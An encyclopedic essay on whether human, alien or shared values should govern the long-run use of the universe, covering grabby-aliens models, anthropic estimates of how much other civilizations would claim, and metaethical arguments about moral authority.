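# Whose values should govern the long-run use of the universe: human, alien or shared

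## The question and the ideas it rests on

If civilizations can spread between stars and galaxies, someone's values will eventually determine how most matter and energy are used. Whether those values should be human, alien or a mixture is a question in ethics. It also draws on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true.

Suppose Earth's descendants could settle a distant, uninhabited galaxy and would use its stars to support a great many long and happy lives. A second civilization could reach the same galaxy a little later, and would build enormous libraries of mathematics there and keep only a few caretakers alive to tend them. If Earth's descendants don't go, the second civilization gets the galaxy. Who should have it? Should that depend on who arrives first, who is stronger, whose use of the stars is better, or what the two would agree to if they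 could talk?

Nothing in physics obviously rules the case out. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2016) modelled civilizations that start very far apart and expand as fast as they can. Where two domains meet, a boundary forms and expansion in that direction stops. Olson found that if a young civilization can already see another at a cosmological distance, then in almost any plausible case it will end up with a smaller domain than it could otherwise have had. By the same reasoning, a civilization that never expands leaves more for its neighbours.

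### Status, authority and power

People who argue over whose values should govern the galaxy may be asking different questions. Some ask whose interests count for their own sake (moral status), others ask whose judgement of what is good deserves trust (authority), and others ask who will in fact be in control (power).

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the second civilization in the example instead consisted of creatures who feel pain, love their young and make plans, anyone who thinks that a human stranger counts morally would find it hard to say why these creatures should not. But they might also believe that suffering ennobles, and want to fill the galaxy with young whom they put through terrible ordeals. We could then consistently say that their interests count as much as ours and that their judgement about what to do with a galaxy is bad. Their plan looks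 bad largely because the young who would suffer under it count morally.

Conversely, a civilization of machines that felt nothing might have no moral status, since nothing could go well or badly for it, yet its conclusions about ethics might be more reliable than anyone else's.

Power is also different from authority. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about the norms that very advanced civilizations might share, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a sleeping compartment on a train where the other passengers have all asked to keep the window open. A passenger strong enough to shut it may still have moral reason to leave it open. Bostrom also describes a visitor who has reason to follow the rules of someone else's house even when they seem odd and misguided. The visitor defers without trusting the host's judgement, so deference is a poor sign of authority.

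Bostrom asks why, if there are moral truths to discover, we should expect our own species, with its peculiar evolutionary path and troubled history, to be better at discovering them than the average advanced civilization. This is a fair challenge to our confidence in our own moral authority, but it doesn't show that any particular alien civilization is reliable or that human interests shouldn't count.

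A smaller dispute on Earth already mixes these questions. In 1974 the radio astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a 1,679-bit picture towards a star cluster some 21,000 light years away. According to Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026), some people were angry that nobody had asked their permission. Bill Diamond, the head of the SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) Institute, says the question of who gets to speak for humanity is one reason such messages are so controversial. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who helped to write the first protocols for a confirmed signal, worries more about power, because the recipients might be violent.

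Diamond thinks the fear is misguided. He argues that any civilization able to pick up the message would have had to survive the dangers of its own technology, and would therefore probably have become benevolent. Michaud replies that we don't know. Even if Diamond is right, a civilization that showed enough restraint at home to survive pollution and climate change could be peaceful and still want a galaxy for purposes that humans would find worthless, such as building mathematical libraries.

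### The basic terms

A *value source* is any person, group, species or civilization whose values could govern the use of resources. In the example, Earth's descendants are one and the library builders are another.

Artificial minds made on Earth count as an Earth-originating value source, even if their values are not human, because they could take the galaxy from the library builders just as humans could. If an asteroid wiped out life on Earth next year, the galaxy would go to the library builders. If an artificial intelligence replaced humanity and then spread through space, the galaxy would go to that intelligence instead. Bostrom groups the possibilities in much the same way, since his advice covers both a superintelligent civilization that humanity turns into and independent AIs that "emanate" from it. An AI built on Earth could still have values further from human ones than some aliens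 do.

The *reachable universe* consists of the galaxies that a civilization starting now could reach before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. It is smaller than the observable universe. *Cosmological horizons* (2025) explains that the observable universe ends at the particle horizon, the greatest distance from which light could have reached us by now. Telescopes can detect light that left very distant galaxies long ago, but because the expansion is accelerating, many of those galaxies are now beyond the reach of any ship, however fast. The Andromeda galaxy is reachable, while the most distant galaxies in the James Webb Space Telescope's images are not.

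*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is correct and two civilizations disagree about whether pain is bad, at least one of them is mistaken, just as it would be if they disagreed about the mass of the electron. *Moral anti-realism* denies that such truths exist and holds that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On that view, the library builders can want something different from what Earth's descendants want without having overlooked anything.

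For a realist, moral authority is a kind of expertise, and one can ask which civilization has more of it. An anti-realist has to explain authority differently, perhaps by saying that a person should trust whoever best works out what that person would want after long reflection. An alien might be good at working this out too, but its own wants would carry no special weight.

A *universalist ethics* gives no extra weight to one's own species or civilization. If a universalist learned that an alien civilization would fill the galaxy with better lives than Earth's descendants would, without doing more harm to anyone, the universalist would hope that the aliens got the galaxy.

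*Universe-wide values* are preferences about what happens everywhere, including places that the holder can never affect or observe. Someone who wants no creature tortured in any galaxy has such values. A civilization with purely self-regarding values might want only safety and comfort for its own citizens, and would not care what happened to a galaxy it had no use for. The usual argument for universe-wide values, given in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, is that suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, wherever and whenever it happens, even in worlds so remote that no information from them can ever reach us.

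Values about the whole universe can be partial rather than universalist. For example, a person could want humans to flourish in every galaxy and care about no one else.

### A short history

Academic philosophers now tend to be somewhat suspicious of an interest in extraterrestrial life. The philosopher Tim Mulgan, in *The ethics of ET*, calls this a historical anomaly. The Epicureans of ancient Greece argued that in an infinite universe every possible form of life must recur infinitely many times. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, as astronomers showed that the Earth is one of many planets and the Sun one of many stars, informed people generally assumed that the universe was full of intelligent beings. One of their main arguments was that God, or Nature, does nothing in vain, so a cosmos this large cannot be home to just one small race of rational creatures. Leibniz held that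 the best of all possible worlds is infinitely full of life, and he pointed to the tiny organisms that the microscope had recently revealed.

Scientists returned to the subject of alien life in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see nobody if there are so many planets. In 1960 Drake searched for other civilizations from the observatory at Green Bank, West Virginia (Central Florida Public Media, *Searching for life in the universe*, 2026). His project, Ozma, was the first modern experiment of its kind, according to Williams (*A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*, 2026). Philosophers interested in the very long run returned to the ethical question. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, concerns outcomes that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The phrase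 covers more than humans and allows that intelligent life may also have begun elsewhere. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) asked how far we should promote the values of distant agents with whom we can never have contact.

### Mulgan's argument from silence

Mulgan also offers his own argument connecting the search for aliens to the dispute over moral realism. Humans will only ever explore a tiny part of the galaxy. If life began independently twice in that part, it must have begun a vast number of times, and Fermi's puzzle would be much harder to solve.

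Mulgan sorts answers to the puzzle into four groups. Life may be rare, or intelligence may be. Intelligent species may be common but unable to build lasting civilizations among the stars, an answer he calls Cantian, from "can't". Or they may be able to but choose not to, which he calls Wontian. Finding life elsewhere would rule out the first answer, and finding intelligence elsewhere would rule out the second. Exceptions are a problem for the other two, because one lucky species could overcome the practical barrier or one maverick group could decide to expand, and either would be visible for a very long time.

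According to Mulgan, a strong form of moral realism would solve the Wontian's problem. *Normative non-naturalism* holds that some moral facts do not reduce to the natural facts that science studies. Mulgan suggests that no civilization could learn to manipulate the universe on a large and lasting scale without also discovering these facts, and that the discovery would transform what it wanted, so every species capable of conquering the stars would lose the desire to. He calls this view Kantian Wontianism, after Kant's idea that moral knowledge moves any rational being to act. He claims only that if this view is the best explanation of the silence, finding life elsewhere would raise the probability that non-naturalism is true.

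These values would have to be strange. Civilizations that followed total utilitarianism, the view that agents should maximize the sum of welfare, would fill the galaxy with happy beings, and we would have noticed. So Mulgan needs values that lead to less conspicuous behavior, such as a wish to contemplate the universe without interfering in it, or even a conviction that nothing is worth doing. He also thinks the story fits well with belief in a God, though possibly one to whom humans do not matter. In his book *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), he argues that the universe has a purpose and that humans are irrelevant to it.

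This argument has two serious weaknesses. The first is that the discovery Mulgan thinks most likely is a modest one, such as microbes under the ice of some moon. Microbes would show that life is common, but intelligence could still be rare, and its rarity could then become by far the most probable explanation for the silence. The second is the supposed link between engineering and ethics. Humans have built radio telescopes and nuclear weapons while disagreeing about nearly everything in morality. Mulgan answers that only a lasting civilization breaks the silence, and that lasting may require a deeper understanding. It may, but caution and good organization seem sufficient for survival, and a thoroughly selfish civilization could have both.

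If Mulgan were right, the dispute over the galaxy would never arise, because Earth's descendants and the library builders would both learn the same truths along the way and lose interest in expanding. It can arise only if at least one civilization is able to expand and still wants to.

### What anyone has found so far

Nobody has found an extraterrestrial civilization. In October 2026, BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I’m very optimistic there's life out there* reported that there was still no sign of any life beyond Earth.

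Searches for alien transmissions do find candidate signals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures*, reanalyzed observations of 33 planetary systems that the Chinese radio telescope FAST made in 2021. They found a narrowband signal from the direction of the star K2-155 that appeared in only one of the telescope's 19 beams and drifted in frequency at a rate a moving transmitter could produce. But it showed up in just one of the two polarizations, and similar features appeared near the same frequency when the telescope pointed at three other stars that day. The team concluded that human or instrumental interference was the more plausible source. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes about four hours of listening to the third confirmed object from interstellar space. All seven candidate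 signals turned out to be interference from the instruments.

Government files on unidentified objects have added no firmer evidence. The Pentagon's 2024 review of decades of sightings found no evidence of alien life (Tucker, 2024, *Pentagon report*). The Pentagon has been releasing more files since May 2026, but its own office still has no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology, although hundreds of cases remain unresolved (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*). The eighth batch includes military video of white dots and a 1953 sighting that the Air Force attributed to a cloud, according to CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"*.

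The more actively debated claims concern simple life. ScienceAlert's *We Surveyed Scientists About Aliens. Their Answers Were Revealing* (2026) looks back at a 2025 press release that announced the "strongest hints yet". In *Has NASA already found life on Mars?*, the journalist Nadia Drake reports that some scientists think their colleagues have been too cautious about Mars. Mulgan points out that life on Mars could share its origin with life on Earth, so even a confirmed Martian microbe might not show that life began twice.

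Arguments about who should have the galaxy therefore weigh possible outcomes by their probability. Bostrom thinks it is very far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains another civilization, although an infinite universe would contain infinitely many. The example depends on the chance that someone else would take this particular galaxy, which researchers try to estimate by modeling how common civilizations are.

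Let *p* be that chance, *E* the value of what Earth's descendants would do with the galaxy, and *A* the value of what the others would do with it, counting an unused galaxy as zero. If Earth's descendants settle the galaxy, they add *E* − *p* × *A* to the expected value of the universe. If *p* is one half and both uses have positive value, staying home is better only if the others' use would be more than twice as valuable as ours. If *A* is negative, settling adds more than *E*.

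The sum is easy to calculate, but it puts *E* and *A* on a single scale, and the library builders would fill in the numbers differently. A realist can say that one set of numbers is closer to the truth, while an anti-realist has to specify whose scale is being used.

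## How much other civilizations would use in any case

The chance that someone else would take the galaxy depends on how far civilizations can travel, how common they are and whether they choose to go. We can learn much about how far they can travel from physics, but little about the other two.

### What limits a civilization's reach

Cosmic expansion limits how much of the universe a civilization can ever reach. Tristan Cook (2022), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, puts the reachable universe at about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord.

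That figure assumes travel at the speed of light. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilization that expands at 80% of light speed reaches only about half as much, and one that expands at half of light speed reaches an eighth. These fractions also assume that the ships maintain their speed. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying Anthropic Effects on the Fermi Paradox*, calculates that a probe launched at 80% of light speed would be travelling at only 56% of light speed after coasting for ten billion years, because the expansion of the universe slows it relative to the galaxies around it. Ships could make up for this by occasionally stopping at a galaxy, gathering energy and accelerating again.

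Starting billions of years earlier lets a civilization reach much more of the universe, but starting a century earlier makes almost no difference. By Finnveden's figures, a civilization that set out five billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume that we can, and one that sets out ten billion years from now will reach only 15% of our volume. After roughly 100 billion years, travel will be possible only within groups of galaxies that gravity holds together, and ours has a little over 50 members. According to Cook, a delay of one century reduces the volume that a civilization expanding at half of light speed can reach by about 0.000002%.

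A civilization can spread until it meets another civilization's domain or until the expansion of the universe stops it. Which happens first depends on how many neighbours it has.

### The grabby aliens model

The best-known attempt to estimate this is *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. It defines "grabby" civilizations as ones that expand steadily, visibly change the space they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. Its model builds on Olson's and uses three numbers: a power that describes how the chance of a civilization appearing rises with time, a timescale, and a speed of expansion.

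The power comes from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Dead matter has to go through several steps to become a civilization, such as forming simple life and then complex life. Carter calls a step hard if it would usually take far longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available, *T*, so the chance of completing *n* of them in sequence is roughly proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has about 64 times the chance of producing a civilization. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell needs several unlikely mutations to become a tumour.

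We can roughly estimate *n* from Earth's history. On the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however difficult each one was. If Earth's habitable window lasts 5.4 billion years and contains *e* hard steps, each step and the time left after the last one should take about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which gives *e* ≈ 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which gives *e* ≈ 12.5. After some corrections, Hanson and colleagues settle on *n* = 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

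A power this high makes humanity look early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and under the power law advanced life is much more likely to appear on planets that last longer. If those stars' planets can support advanced life, most civilizations should arise long after now. With a power of 6, humans are among the first 11% of arrivals even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, humans are among the first 1%.

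Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no new civilization can arise in the space they hold. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen early, so our date is not surprising.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. In their model, by the time a typical grabby civilization arises, others already control a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we should see some of their domains as patches much larger than the full Moon. Civilizations expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after their light does, so few places would offer a view of them before they arrived. Hanson and colleagues get the timescale by treating today as a typical date for a grabby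 civilization to begin, whether or not humans ever become one.

In this model, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and Earth's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density the model uses, the reachable universe contains roughly 40 billion galaxies, so even the largest domain would be less than 0.1% of it. Civilizations run into their neighbours long before cosmic expansion stops them.

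All of this assumes that our early date needs explaining. Cook rebuilt the model with eight uncertain quantities, applied the same rule for learning from our own existence, and reached the opposite conclusion, with about 85% confidence that Earth's descendants would never meet a grabby civilization. The planets of long-lived red dwarf stars may be unable to support advanced life, in which case we are not early and no deadline is needed to explain our date. If those planets certainly can support it, Cook's result reverses and agrees with Hanson's. Cook also suspects an error in the original paper.

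Much therefore depends on conditions around small stars. Their planets tend to keep one face towards the star, and stellar flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that ocean worlds would escape most of these problems, and that the problems rule out advanced life only if it has to follow a path much like Earth's, but nobody knows how many paths to advanced life there are.

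### Rare life and quiet civilizations

The opposite view is that there may be no other civilizations. Estimates of their number, such as the Drake equation's, usually multiply factors like how many stars form, how many of those have planets, and how many of those planets develop life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object to using a single best guess for each factor when some are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

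Suppose we give even odds to there being ten million other civilizations in the observable universe and to there being none. The average is five million, which makes the lack of any sign of them seem deeply mysterious, even though there is a one in two chance that we are alone. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replace best guesses with realistic ranges of uncertainty, they find a substantial probability that the observable universe contains no other intelligent life. Cook reports that they put the probability of fewer than one civilization existing there now at 38%. These estimates do not yet account for the fact that we see no sign of other civilizations, which strengthens the case for rare life, as Sandberg's popular summary of the paper explains.

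Civilizations can be rare and still fill the universe, though. In Hanson's model, grabby civilizations do so at about one per million galaxies. For the library builders to be missing altogether, civilizations have to be thousands of times rarer than that.

Civilizations could also be common but stay at home. Mulgan's Wontians do so because of what they have learned about ethics, but others might stay because they are content or fear that distant colonies will become rivals. Hanson and colleagues reply that selection favors expansion. Species, cultures and organizations on Earth have repeatedly spread into new territory when they could, and those that spread left more successors, whatever their members' motives. Even if only a tiny fraction of civilizations expand, they will have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

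This seems right for a civilization of competing groups, but it is less convincing for one that agrees on a policy before anybody leaves, because there may then be no variation for selection to act on. Hanson and colleagues think coordination across such distances would be difficult, which is probably true of a civilization that has already spread.

They also calculate how rarely civilizations must become grabby for quiet ones to be common nearby. For us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 can go on to become grabby. For us to expect one to be active there now, the fraction must be below about one in ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. So anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of spreading through space should expect no neighbours in the Milky Way. If the galaxy is instead full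 of quiet civilizations because almost none expand, most of what Earth's descendants left alone would stay unused.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread between the stars without harvesting enough energy for telescopes to notice. That would make the empty sky weaker evidence that no one is expanding. Cook cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies which found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, but this doesn't rule out civilizations that use much less. If expansion is quiet, the library builders might already have spread a long way.

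### Reasoning from one's own existence

One way of reasoning makes rare life close to the least likely assumption, even though it sounds like the cautious one. *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox* calls an early obstacle to life very plausible in itself, but then rates it lower because the more plausible theories of *anthropics* count against it. Anthropics is the study of what to conclude from our existence as observers.

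Imagine that someone tosses a coin. On heads they put one person in a sealed room, and on tails they put a hundred people in a hundred identical rooms. You wake up in one of these rooms. How likely is tails?

The *self-sampling assumption* gives tails a probability of one half, because someone would wake up in a room like yours however the coin landed, so waking up is no evidence about the result. The *self-indication assumption* makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because a hundred times as many people would be in your position if the coin landed tails. Philosophers have argued over cases like this for decades without agreeing.

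Finnveden applies the second rule to civilizations. Suppose a civilization arises once in every 10³⁰, 10²⁰ or 10¹⁰ stars. In a large enough universe there will be copies of our own civilization in all three cases, but ten billion times as many in the second as in the first, so the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the second case over the first by ten billion. The same reasoning would favour the third case even more, but the observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the third case would put a trillion civilizations in it, and one of them would almost certainly have reached us by now. The second case would put about a hundred there, which is compatible with our not having met any.

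The rule therefore raises the estimated density of civilizations to about the highest level consistent with our seeing no signs of others.

This also greatly weakens the argument that civilizations stay at home. If only one in a thousand expands, the same reasoning makes civilizations about a thousand times more common, so the number of expanding ones hardly changes. Finnveden sets aside the more extreme case in which almost none can expand, because Earth's descendants couldn't expand either and the question wouldn't matter. That is reasonable if the obstacle is physical, but less so if other civilizations could expand and choose not to. Earth's descendants might choose differently, and if they stayed at home, no other civilization would expand in their place.

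### Estimates of the recovered share

If Earth's descendants never spread, other civilizations might use some of the resources those descendants would have used. The *recovered share* is the fraction of those resources that other civilizations would use. Finnveden estimated it by simulation.

The estimate starts with how often an Earth-like planet produces a civilization that travels between galaxies. There are about 17 quadrillion planets from which such a civilization could already have reached the Milky Way. None has, so a rate of one in a quadrillion is almost certainly too high. The self-indication assumption favors higher rates, and including it gives a median of about one planet in 26 quadrillion. A simulation then runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, with civilizations arising at random and spreading at 80% of light speed. For each group of galaxies,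 it compares when another civilization would arrive with when probes from Earth would.

If civilizations arise at the median rate, Earth's probes are first to only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and other civilizations would eventually have taken nearly all of that 0.5%. If civilizations are scarcer, Earth gets a much larger domain, and more of it would otherwise have stayed empty. On average across all the rates, Earth's descendants get 5% of the reachable universe, and other civilizations would have used 64% of that. When Finnveden varied assumptions such as those about planet formation and speed, the share that others would have used stayed between roughly 50% and 80%.

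Cook allowed more of the inputs to vary and also found that the anthropic rule matters most. With the self-indication assumption, there will almost certainly be many grabby civilizations within reach, and they would take most of the space that Earth's descendants didn't take. With the self-sampling assumption, Cook gets 85% confidence that there will be none. Both results hold under quite different starting assumptions about how hard it is for life to evolve.

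### How Riché reaches 84%

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, describes the civilization-saturation hypothesis, which states that, when making decisions, we should assume that most of the resources Earth's descendants could use will go to some space-faring civilization whether or not ours ever exists. A post in the same series, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimates this share at 84%.

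Riché calculates the number from a graph in Cook's report, without running a new simulation. The graph shows how much of Earth's share would be lost if Earth's descendants never spread. Riché measures the area under the curve in pixels and finds an average loss of about 16%, so other civilizations would recover 84%. For a conservative estimate, Riché subtracts the 36% loss that Finnveden reports from 100%, which gives the 64% already described.

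The calculation combines a probability distribution for how common space-faring civilizations are, a model of how they expand and block one another, and a weight for each possible universe. The result depends mostly on the weights. Riché weights each possible universe by its probability, by how much Earth's descendants would get in it, and by how many exact copies of us it contains.

The case for counting copies rests on *evidential decision theory*, under which you judge an action by what you should expect to happen given that you take it. An exact copy of you in a distant region will choose whatever you choose. You cannot cause its choice, but you can infer it from your own, so an evidential decision theorist evaluates each option as if you were choosing it in every copy's situation at once. Under *causal decision theory*, you count only the effects of your own action and ignore the copies.

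An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose you are 99% sure that the universe is sparse, so that Earth's descendants would get everything in reach and nobody would replace them. There is a 1% chance that it is crowded, in which case they would get 5% and others would recover four-fifths of that. If you count only one Earth, the sparse case has a weight of 0.99 and the crowded case has a weight of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, so the recovered share overall is about 0.04%. If the crowded universe instead contains 10,000 copies of Earth for every one in the sparse universe, its weight rises to 5 and the recovered share rises to 67%. Most of what your decision affects is then in the crowded universe, even though you are still 99% sure that the universe is sparse.

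The self-indication assumption has the same effect by a different route, since it multiplies the probability of the crowded universe by 10,000 instead of the stakes. A causal decision theorist who accepts it will therefore also get a high recovered share. Either assumption is enough, and the figure collapses only for someone who rejects both. That is the position Riché's estimates without copies describe:

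| How possible universes are weighted | From Finnveden | From Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Counting copies and resources | 64% | 84% |
| Counting copies only | probably slightly over 64% | 90% |
| Counting neither | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| Counting resources only | probably under 1% | probably under 50% |

The 1% is weaker evidence than it looks. Finnveden chose a very pessimistic starting guess, with a median of life arising on one in 10¹⁰⁰ planets, to show that the anthropic argument could overcome it. Someone who rejects that argument has no reason to keep the guess. Cook's 50% is a fairer upper limit, but it is based on the chance that more than a few civilizations are within reach, not on a simulation of what they would take.

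Riché suggests that people who are unsure about decision theory should still act on the higher figure, because far more is at stake under the evidential theory. Riché admits that this argument is not fully rigorous. It would also favor any theory simply because that theory implies our choices have vast effects, which is a good reason to distrust the argument.

The copies exist only if the universe is infinite or enormously large. Cook cites an estimate that the nearest copy of you is 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. Counting copies multiplies the stakes only if value adds up across them, as total utilitarianism holds. For an average utilitarian, who cares about the average level of welfare, more copies do not make a decision more important. Cook finds that someone who reasons this way should be about 85% confident that there is nobody to meet, so the estimate of how much others would use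 depends partly on an ethical theory.

Two smaller corrections work in opposite directions. Riché points out that Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so another species could build a civilization here if humans died out. That would raise the recovered share even in an otherwise empty universe. But stars burn out in the meantime, so civilizations that arise later would have less to use. Riché guesses that this lowers the 84% figure to about 79%. The guess relies on the possibility that advanced civilizations will run mainly on dark energy, dark matter or loose gas, and nobody knows how to get useful work out of the first two. If they depend on starlight, the loss could be considerably larger.

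### A range of estimates

Replying to a comment on the post, Finnveden expressed low confidence in the exact rate at which civilizations arise, but was much more willing to believe that others would take between 30% and 95% of the space in our absence. This range assumes that travel between galaxies is possible and that crowded universes deserve the extra weight. Without that weight, any share from almost nothing to about half is defensible. The commenter, who had written on the subject with Bostrom, thought that much or most of what we can affect might still lie in scenarios where we hardly overlap with aliens.

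Averaging these into one figure would require a probability that the self-indication assumption is correct, and there is no agreed way to find one. We can still use the range to work out how much better the library builders' use of the galaxy would have to be before Earth's descendants should leave it to them. If the recovered share is 95%, their use would have to be about 5% more valuable than ours. At 30% it would have to be more than three times as valuable, and at 1% a hundred times.

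## What could make one civilization's values better than another's

To claim that the library builders would make a galaxy three times as valuable as we would, we need a standard of value. Philosophers disagree about where such a standard could come from, and therefore about what it would mean for aliens to have better values than ours.

### What "better" means on each view

For a moral realist, a civilization has better values if its values are closer to the moral truth. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, explains that realists take this truth to be independent of what people think, or would think after reflection. So if it is wrong to leave a galaxy almost empty of living beings, the library builders are wrong even if they would all still approve after a million years of thought. A civilization might also be right about pain but wrong about promises,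 so a realist needs a further principle for weighing different moral errors against each other.

Anti-realists can make sense of moral mistakes too. Street gives the example of a view on which a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so in *reflective equilibrium*, the state they would reach by revising their judgements until all of them fitted together. If we now think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of our own group, but would drop this belief after reflection, we are mistaken by our own standards. Aliens who already treat outsiders fairly would then have better values than ours on this point, because their values are closer to the ones we would end up with.

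An anti-realist can also condemn a civilization that doesn't share their values. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, imagines two side effects of a medicine. He wouldn't mind losing his taste for Coca-Cola, but he would very much mind losing his aversion to betraying his friends, because by his present standards that would make him contemptible. Our moral attitudes cover people who don't share them, so we can call the social arrangements on another planet unjust even if nobody there objects. Lenman accepts that we might have valued very different things, but sees no reason for this to stop us from applying the values we have.

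A relativist thinks there may be no standard that applies to both civilizations. Calling one's values "better" is then incomplete until someone says whose standard they are using. The philosopher Bernard Williams came close to this position, since he denied that there is any cosmic point of view to judge from. In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan reconstructs his argument that history vindicates an outlook only if people who held the rival outlooks had reason, by their own standards, to see the change as an improvement. Newton's followers had such a reason to accept Einstein, whose theory explains why Newton's works so well in familiar conditions. The defenders of France's old monarchy had no such reason to accept liberal equality, because the liberals' arguments relied on aims they didn't share. Williams thought we could still call the monarchists wrong, but that saying so would add very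 little.

Srinivasan objects that Williams sets a stricter test for ethics than for science. Williams compares modern physics only with its close ancestors, but compares liberalism with all its rivals. Many people have held supernatural beliefs that gave them no reason to welcome modern science. If their resistance doesn't reduce our confidence in physics, the library builders' indifference to our moral arguments doesn't show that there is no truth about who should have the galaxy.

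Kantians think that the same moral principles bind every rational being. Constitutivists reach a similar conclusion by deriving the principles from what it takes to be an agent. On either view, aliens have better values than ours if they follow these principles more faithfully. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity, and that asking aliens whether one should keep promises might reveal more than asking them about the value of pi.

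Lenman tests this approach with the Daleks, the television aliens who care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone else. They are superb logicians and plan well, so they seem rational if rationality requires little more than consistency. If it also requires concern for others, then calling them irrational amounts to calling them wicked, and gives them no new reason to stop. Lenman is arguing against the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that fully rational agents would converge on the same moral judgements. Lenman replies that even if they would, nobody can guarantee that they would converge on ours, and we might lose the argument with the Daleks.

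### The argument from equal reliability

Bostrom asks people who think there is a moral truth to find why our species should be better at finding it than the average advanced civilization. He offers this as a reason to defer to the *cosmic host*, his term for whoever's preferences dominate at the largest scale, when we can guess its views. He adds that the host's members would far surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge, but the argument works even if they are only as reliable as we are.

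Suppose 101 civilizations judge a yes-or-no moral question, such as whether it is wrong to leave a galaxy unused. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* civilizations from 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 98%.

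We can also calculate how much weight to give our own opinion. If we start with even odds, each civilization that votes yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each that votes no divides them by 1.5. A vote of 61 to 40 for yes therefore makes the odds about 5,000 to 1. If we are no more reliable than anyone else, our own judgement also changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so we should change our minds as soon as the others lead against us by more than one vote.

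Bostrom admits that, without a message from the host, our only access to its moral views may be our own thinking about morality. If we imagine 101 alien philosophers who all agree with us, we have counted our own opinion 102 times. He thinks the exercise can still be useful, just as someone in a dispute can benefit from imagining how a disinterested observer would see it. It might help us notice a bias, but it gives us no independent evidence. Bostrom also suggests keeping resources in reserve until we either hear from the host or come close to being its equal. We could then take its views into account, although he warns that the host may also care about what we do now.

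The civilizations might also make the same mistakes. Suppose each is still right 60% of the time overall, but there are two equally common kinds of question. On ordinary questions, each is right 80% of the time. On questions where nearly everyone has the same bias, such as favouring their own kind, each is right only 40% of the time. The majority will be right almost always on the ordinary questions but only about 2% of the time on the others. Overall it will be right about 51% of the time, which is less often than any one civilization. Every civilization that wants a galaxy has an interest in who should control it, so this looks like a question on which everyone would be biased.

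If a civilization's moral judgements have no connection to the truth, each vote is no more reliable than a coin toss, and neither is the majority's verdict. Street's dilemma gives realists reason to worry that this is true of human judgements.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Most people think that their survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that favors should be returned. People could have believed the opposite, but creatures that attacked their young and sought out predators would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to feel similarly inclined to protect their offspring and help those who have groomed them.

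Street argues that natural selection influenced our moral beliefs indirectly. It gave our ancestors unreflective tendencies to feel that some things call for certain responses, and these tendencies influenced the judgements people made once they could reason and speak. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel called upon to kill offspring that were not their own, and females might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only as far as it helped the community.

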